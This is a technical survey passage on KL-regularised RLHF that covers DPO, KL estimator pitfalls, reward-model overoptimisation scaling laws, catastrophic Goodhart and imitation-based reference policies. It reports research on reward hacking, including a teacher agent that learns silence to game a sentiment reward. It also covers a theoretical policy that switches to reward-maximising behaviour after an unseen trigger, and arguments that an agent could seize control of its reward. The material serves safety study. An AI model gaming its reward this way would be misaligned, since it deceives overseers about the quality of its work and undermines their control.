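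A controller that adapts the KL coefficient can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. The reward began to drop midway through training because the policy had already moved so far from the reference policy that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without any penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger KL.

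Most developers have since returned to a small fixed β. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Under the exact formula, at β = 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds in the target distribution by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Unless the reward differences were tiny, training at this β probably stops far short of the target distribution.

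### DPO turns the formula into a loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. It starts from the formula for the target policy, rearranged to give the reward as in the earlier proof: $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the trained policy $\pi$ in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the predicted chance that people prefer $y_w$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

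$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

When a policy is trained directly on preference pairs, β determines how far it must move from the reference to match a given preference. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time. To match that, the policy must multiply the reference's odds between the two answers by $4^{1/\beta}$, which is 4 at β = 1 and about a million at β = 0.1. If the data contain only one label per pair, the preferred answer appears to win 100% of the time, so the loss keeps falling however large the odds become, at any β.

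The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Lambert's *Regularization* describes a variant that adds a term rewarding a high absolute probability for the preferred answer.

### Is it reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference?

Korbak and colleagues' reading, with the reference policy as prior and the target as posterior, can be made literal. Subtract a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero. Then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that answer $y$ is acceptable. By Bayes' rule,

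$$P(y\mid\text{acceptable})\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the target distribution. In the four-answer example with β = 1, subtracting 2 from each proxy reward makes A and B acceptable with probability 0.37, C with 0.14 and D with 1.

Developers can sample answers from the target policy without any training. They draw an answer from the reference policy, keep it with its acceptance probability, and draw again if they reject it. This takes about three draws per kept answer at β = 1 and about 100 at β = 0.1. Developers can therefore choose a target separately from the method of reaching it, and could in principle examine the target before paying for a training run.

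In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward alone makes the model collapse onto the top-scoring text, and that methods for matching a target distribution work even when they don't maximise an expected reward.

Other researchers disputed this in online discussion of the work. They argued that if the reward is right and the user wants one answer, the model should give the best answer every time, just as a route planner should return the shortest path. If the user wants ten different answers, the reward should be higher for varied answers, because staying close to web text is an odd way to get variety. They saw the KL penalty as a practical device that maintains exploration and slows the policy's changes enough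 for the reward model to keep up. Some also doubted that the Bayesian picture suits a model that uses tools or holds a conversation, where the outcome depends on both the environment and the model's text.

The main reply was that nobody has a perfect reward model. A prior learned from human writing carries information about good answers that the reward leaves out, so a Bayesian would not rely on the reward alone. The two sides agree on the algebra and mostly disagree about how far designers can trust the reward. The case for a prior is strong when the reward comes from a model trained on a few thousand comparisons, and much weaker when it comes from a program that checks arithmetic.

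### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the exact KL would require a sum over every possible answer, so training code estimates it from the answers that the policy samples. Write $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled answer. The two common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

Both estimators average to the KL divergence when the samples come from the current policy (on-policy sampling). For $k_1$ this is the definition of KL. $k_3$ adds $\rho-1$ to $k_1$, and this term averages to zero because ρ averages to $\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=1$.

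$k_3$ is attractive because it is usually less noisy than $k_1$. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 60% and 40%. The true KL is 0.020. The $k_1$ estimate is 0.182 for the first answer and −0.223 for the second, while $k_3$ gives 0.016 and 0.027. This advantage shrinks as the policy moves further from the reference. At 90% and 10%, both estimators have a standard deviation of about 0.67.

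An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of $k$ for a given answer and how often the policy gives that answer, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

If the code adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, it gets only the first part. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as in RLHF with PPO, it gets only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the first part for both estimators:

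$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_1]=\sum_y\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum_y\pi=0,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=-\sum_y\pi\,\rho\,\nabla\log\pi=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty, while putting $k_3$ in the loss penalises forward KL instead of reverse KL. (Tang and Munos swap the names "forward" and "reverse".) The common description of GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. Tang and Munos regard this as a bug, because the penalty comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise. They also point out that half the squared log-ratio, a biased estimate of KL, gives the correct gradient when differentiated.

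*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table combines the training results with the expected gradients when a whole answer is treated as one action.

| Estimator and position | Penalty that the gradient reduces | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
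| $k_1$ in the loss | None | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

The third row follows from subtracting the forward-KL gradient from the full gradient. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, and the sign of the bias may explain why it is so destructive. Reducing "reverse KL minus forward KL" tends to increase forward KL, so the supposed penalty can reward the policy for abandoning the reference model's answers.

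Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward did better. With the Qwen model at β = 0.05, it scored on average 6% higher (relative) on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training domain. With the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Some of this difference may come from the penalty's strength rather than its direction, since the same β keeps the policy at different distances from the reference model under the two options.

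Forward KL also leads to a different target, $\pi(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the four-answer example, this formula gives the following results.

| β | D under reverse KL | D under forward KL | True reward, reverse | True reward, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 12.4% | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 76.5% | 0.62 | 0.22 |
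| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.6% | 0.004 | 0.09 |

At the two stronger settings, forward KL allows the policy to put much more probability on the overrated answer. At the weakest setting, it does slightly better because it heavily penalises eliminating A and B.

Using $k_3$ in the loss instead of a correct reverse-KL gradient may not matter while the policy stays near the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the two methods gave similar rewards at each level of KL. They expected this because forward and reverse KL are almost equal when the policies are close. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the gap between the policies was much larger, and $k_3$ in the loss did little to reduce reverse KL.

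An early token in an answer affects which tokens follow, and so affects the KL penalties on them. Code that differentiates a separate KL loss for each token ignores this effect, which adds another source of error. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included the later penalties reduced KL faster than the best token-by-token version.

### What Gao and colleagues measured in 2022

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies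 and used the gold model to measure true reward.

They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL from the original policy is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

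where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

In both formulas, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls as KL increases. It returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak's KL for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL to achieve the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

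Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained, because random noise alone would not cause it. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy reward would always raise the true reward, though by less than the proxy reward. With larger proxies, $b$ was smaller and the true reward declined more slowly. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, as the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

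These experiments mostly used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL but brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward. The penalised run stopped earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as an unpenalised run would if training were cut short. This is compatible with the theory, because the target distribution has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, but that doesn't guarantee higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth of KL, and they couldn't explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

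The same curve later appeared in DPO and related methods, which overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

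$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect information about the rewards. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of these exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ at most.

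The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with $\log M$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that answers are independent, but a reward model generalises from one real answer to another, so the proof alone is weak evidence about language models. The experiments are better evidence, because the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule also implies steeply diminishing returns. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power.

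### Which recipes still use the penalty

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026. The reward in RLHF comes from a learned model of human preferences, and the policy can exploit that model's errors.

Training on verifiable rewards, such as a correct final answer or a passed test, has moved away from the KL penalty. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation. He reports that the team behind GLM-5 removed it for the same reason, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe he co-wrote for training agents that work in a computer terminal, also sets β to 0. In tests for TMax, a small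 penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

A policy can stay close to the original model even without the penalty. Lambert cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model, and that the KL from the original model predicts how much of its earlier skills a model forgets. This tendency makes the penalty less necessary for preserving those skills, but it can't be relied on as a safeguard when the reward is wrong.

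The best argument for keeping the penalty with verifiable rewards is stability. Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning that the policy trains on answers from a slightly older copy of itself. Shah and colleagues found that such runs could become unstable without a penalty, and that either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised them. They used a β of only 0.005 in one set of these runs. They note, however, that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

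Agent developers increasingly address the instability directly. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks ran beyond about ten turns, and the main problem was a mismatch between the policy that generated the answers and the one being updated. Several recent methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two policies differ too much. This limits each update but doesn't tie the policy to the original model, so many small updates can still move the policy far towards an overrated answer.

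## Where a KL penalty fails to prevent exploitation

A policy can exploit errors in its reward even with a correctly computed KL penalty. The penalty limits the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. This gives little protection if a tiny shift of probability can produce an enormous false reward, or if the reference policy is a poor guide to what a trustworthy person would do.

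### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study what happens when the error is occasionally huge. The result depends on how quickly huge errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually stays above $e^{-at}$ for every positive rate $a$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

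Their main theorem is that if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL from the reference as small as we like. To prove it, we shift the rewards so that the reference's average is 0, and write $\bar F(t)$ for the probability that its answer scores above $t$. We then build a new policy by scaling up the probabilities of all answers that score above $t$ until they total $c/t$, and scaling down the rest to compensate.

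The average rises by at least about $c$, because nearly $c/t$ of the probability has moved from ordinary answers to answers worth more than $t$. The cost is

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}\;\le\;\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ is smaller than $at$ for any $a > 0$ once $t is large enough, so the KL is then smaller than $ca$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the KL goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain stays at $c$.

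The table shows this construction with $c=1$ for a power law, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and for an exponential distribution, where it is $e^{-t}$. The average reward rises by about 1.5 in every row for the power law and by about 1 for the exponential.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
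| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the exponential distribution, making the exploits rarer and more extreme saves nothing. With the power law, it makes them almost free.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models by multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the reweighted and original policies then equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. Every distribution over complete texts corresponds to some next-token policy, so a language model with these properties exists in principle.

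If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, a small KL divergence provably keeps its average from moving far. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error in the proxy is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because in this limit the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, apart from very rare exploits, so the training has achieved nothing. Whether those exploits do serious harm is a separate question.

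The formula for the target distribution also fails here, because with a heavy tail of high rewards the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite at every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL would both grow without limit than that training would find the low-KL policies in their proof. If both did, the true reward might grow as well.

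They worry more about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits raise both the proxy reward and the KL, so to stay on target the policy must exploit less often or give up some quality. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, giving up quality reduces that reward less. The argument is informal, and they present the result as likely, not proven.

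The same problem occurs without a KL penalty. Suppose we keep only the answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining answers falls back to what it was before any selection, because an extremely high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error alone.

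### When light tails are enough

The result reverses if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. The target distribution explains why. Write $V$ for the true reward and $X$ for the error. The target multiplies each answer's probability by

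$$e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. The policy ends up with the same distribution of true reward as if it had trained on the true reward, and it merely collects some large errors along the way. (The tails need to be a little lighter than exponential for this to work at every β, because with exponential tails $Z$ becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

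Independence is a very strong assumption. It means that we can't learn anything about an answer's quality from how much the proxy overrates it. In the four-answer example, the assumption fails because the entire error is on D, a wrong answer.

Exploitation can also occur when the errors average out at each level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. Selecting for an extremely high proxy reward then yields almost only mediocre answers with large errors. They say that the average true reward approaches 0 as the selection threshold rises, but it should approach 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. In either case, the true reward stops improving.

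They use the same idea to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Features that the proxy scores too highly may also make an answer worse.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The small model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama text is the better test, because nobody uses a random-token generator as a reference policy.

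Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so they also used a method for attacking language models to search for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best sequence scored only a couple of points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points on average. A policy could gain far more for the same KL by giving only the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own answers.

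This is decent evidence that these two models are not vulnerable in practice. It doesn't rule out heavy tails in sequences the search missed, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. Starling also dates from 2023, and reward models have changed a lot since then.

A 2026 follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, gives some reason to think that the finding still holds. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers, but at a power of 10 it turns a reward of 2 into 1,024 and 3 into 59,049. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, with GRPO.

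Zhang and colleagues compared KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. In the second row of the power-law example, where some answers become 100 million times as likely, the KL is 0.0017 nats and the order-2 divergence is 9.2. Zhang and colleagues report that the higher-order penalties reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to a stronger reward model used as a judge. Their theorem is weaker than these results, since it limits how far the proxy reward can rise but does not guarantee quality.

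They also show that best-of-n sampling avoids the worst of the problem, because the average proxy reward grows only as a power of $\log n$. Best-of-n can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely, so it can't produce the enormous probability ratios that the theorem depends on.

### Bounded rewards can still be wrong

According to Kwa and colleagues, a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward over the reference policy to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats can therefore gain at most 0.03, so it cannot get a large increase in reward while staying that close to the reference policy.

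Bounding a reward can itself introduce an error. In Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent, financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so clipping the rewards would give the agent no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. For Atari games, researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

Bounding the reward also does not prevent ordinary exploitation. In the four-answer example, the proxy reward never exceeds 2, yet at β = 0.1 the policy gives the wrong answer 99.6% of the time. The proxy's error is on answers the reference policy rarely gives, so a check of ordinary outputs is unlikely to find it.

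*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation when the reward comes from a language-model judge. Its simplified model has one good answer and many bad ones, which the judge overrates. Suppose the reference gives a bad answer 1% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 bad answers. The judge scores each bad answer +1, though its true reward is −1, and correctly scores the good answer 0. The judge looks accurate on samples from the reference, with an average error of only 0.02. Yet at β = 0.1, the target distribution puts 99.5% of its probability on bad answers.

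Experts can label some of the model's outputs to correct the judge, but Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labelling ordinary outputs can be extremely inefficient. With these numbers, their theorem implies that even 186,000 labels would leave bad answers with at least 73% of the probability, with 95% confidence. Their alternative, envelope sampling, starts from a policy already trained on the uncorrected judge and puts extra weight on its less likely outputs, so that it covers the answers that could become common under any reward close to the judge's. Fewer than 20,000 labels would then be enough to find every bad answer, again with 95% confidence.

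The comparison assumes that each expert label corrects the judge only on the labelled answer, whereas a real judge would generalise from one bad answer to similar ones. It also depends on the method's assumption that the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's, which its inventors admit people usually can't verify. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the exploitation, but correcting it with ordinary samples did not.

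The KL penalty can still help with current reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained with PPO on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with the penalty than without it. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the penalty by itself can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### When the reference is an imitation

The reference policy can be a problem as well as the reward, though this section has so far treated it as safe. A language model's reference policy is a network trained to predict text that people wrote, so it only approximates how those people write. The penalty keeps the policy close to this approximation, even though designers may trust only the people themselves.

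Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that a policy can be close in KL to an imitator, and the imitator close to the trusted person it imitates, without the policy being close to that person. KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is fairly near C. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL from the person to the imitator is 0.01 nats. If a policy copies the imitator exactly, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the person is infinite.

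Training an imitator on human data reduces the forward KL, from the person to the imitator, which hardly penalises the imitator for leaving a little probability on things that people never do. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. If a policy always takes an action to which the imitator gives 1% probability, its KL from the imitator is only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 20 nats would allow a policy to always take an action to which the imitator gives a probability of one in 485 million.

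A careful imitator has good reason to keep this probability. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised Bayesian imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives a hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write as a program a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. For any hypothesis that fits the data well, a slightly longer program describes a demonstrator who behaves the same way until some event $E$ happens, and then pursues maximum reward. If $E$ has never happened, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour one over the other.

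If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to reward-maximising behaviour from then on. Switching to that behaviour adds at most $\Delta$ bits (about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats) in total to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the policy continues it and however the demonstrators really behave.

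More training data helps little. The policy has to wait for an event that the data don't contain, but there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also save its KL budget by imitating the reference until one occurs.

How worrying this is depends on the size of $\Delta$. The instructions have to specify the event, the reward, a search for a good policy and a number setting the target reward. If they took 500 bits, the switch would require a KL divergence of about 350 nats, far more than the 10 nats or so over which Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n sampling. But the theorem's budget covers an agent's whole lifetime. A penalty that permits 0.001 nats per token would permit 350 nats after 350,000 tokens, which a long-running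 agent could easily generate.

The theorem also matters only if near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, based on earlier arguments that an agent in the real world could get the highest reward by taking control of how people assign it.

Replacing KL with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is not recommended. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the reference policy imitates the trusted person perfectly. KL at least keeps an action impossible if the reference policy gives it zero probability.

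### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the problem in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, as the reference policy for an agent that played a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral also played the student. Another model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

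The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not make it work. A weak penalty stopped constraining the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and a stronger one prevented it from learning at all. So they built a hard limit into the policy, a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation that the policy divided among the tokens.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a conversation full of empty replies collects many small rewards. Nearly all the KL came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL. The teacher also used some of the budget on a single switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing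 or guarantee that every reply was empty, but the teacher still used most of it to move towards silence.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts from different policies. It rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

In one experiment, doubling the conversation length while keeping the total KL budget the same halved the KL per token. Silence was still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and it became more frequent with 20. A low KL per token therefore doesn't guarantee familiar behaviour over a long conversation.

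Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent had moved further from real people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. This is plausible, but they could not measure it. They also could not rerun the experiment with a perfect model of human teachers, so the poor reward alone might have caused much of the damage. They ran only seven agents and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

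### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a different kind of reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. If one model assigns two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another assigns them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 40%.

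If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so a policy with finite KL from the imitator can't take that action either.

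The imitator asks for help less and less often, because the sum of the cubes of its query probabilities is finite. In a toy example with about half a million candidate models, it chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

Exact computation is infeasible for anything like a language model, and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. An ensemble of networks could approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because it could leave out the model that matters. People must also stay available to answer questions, and a policy tied to human behaviour may lose some of the benefits of superhuman ability.

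### When the reference is too sure of itself

The Bayesian imitator gives too much probability to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neural network fitted to a few demonstrations can instead give almost all the probability to one action in situations that were not in its training data.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* documents such a failure in simulated robots. The reference was a network that predicted a normal distribution over the expert's actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Maximum-likelihood training fits the network to the expert's actions only in the states that the expert visited. It doesn't force the variance to be high in other states, and in practice the variance there fell to nearly zero.

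The penalty's pull on an action $a$ is proportional to

$$\beta\,\frac{a-\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the action is 0.5 away from the reference's average, the fraction is 50 at a variance of 0.01 and 500 at a variance of 0.001. The penalty therefore pulls the policy hardest in the states where the reference is least reliable, and it pulls towards arbitrary actions. This is why the gradients exploded in the earlier test with a shrinking spread.

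Giving the reference policy a minimum variance stops the KL from exploding but doesn't solve the problem. The variance also needs to increase away from the demonstrations, so that the penalty weakens where the reference has little data. In a test on a simulated hand that had to open a door, every reference had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and only the variance differed. With variances from ordinary neural-network methods, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, success approached 100%.

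The Gaussian process was slower but still practical at this scale. On a simulated running robot, each round of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 data points and 47 seconds with 15,000, compared with 12 seconds without it in both cases.

An over-confident reference holds the policy back, so it leads to exploitation indirectly, when β is lowered to compensate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a strong penalty towards a poor reference limits performance, while a weaker one lets the policy exploit the proxy again. Because a single β applies in every state, lowering it to avoid poor guidance in unfamiliar states also weakens the protection in familiar ones.

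Language models usually avoid the worst of this because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, with a KL of zero. The robots' policies did not start as copies of their reference, which was fitted separately, so the penalty affected them from the beginning. A language model could have the same problem if its developers used a different model as the reference, particularly one they had fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations.

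## Conservative offline reinforcement learning

A KL penalty works well only if its reference policy is good. Conservative methods come from offline reinforcement learning and rely on a fixed dataset instead of a reference policy. Each record contains a state $s$, the action $a$ that the behaviour policy took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.

### How errors spread from untried actions

Q-learning trains its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ to match the target

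$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The target for one step uses the estimate for the next step, which is called bootstrapping. Everything in the target comes from the data except the action $a'$, which is chosen by a maximum over every possible action in $s'$, including those the behaviour policy never took there. $Q$ is never trained directly on those actions, so the network has to extrapolate their values. The resulting mistakes are called extrapolation error, and the maximum favours values that are too high.

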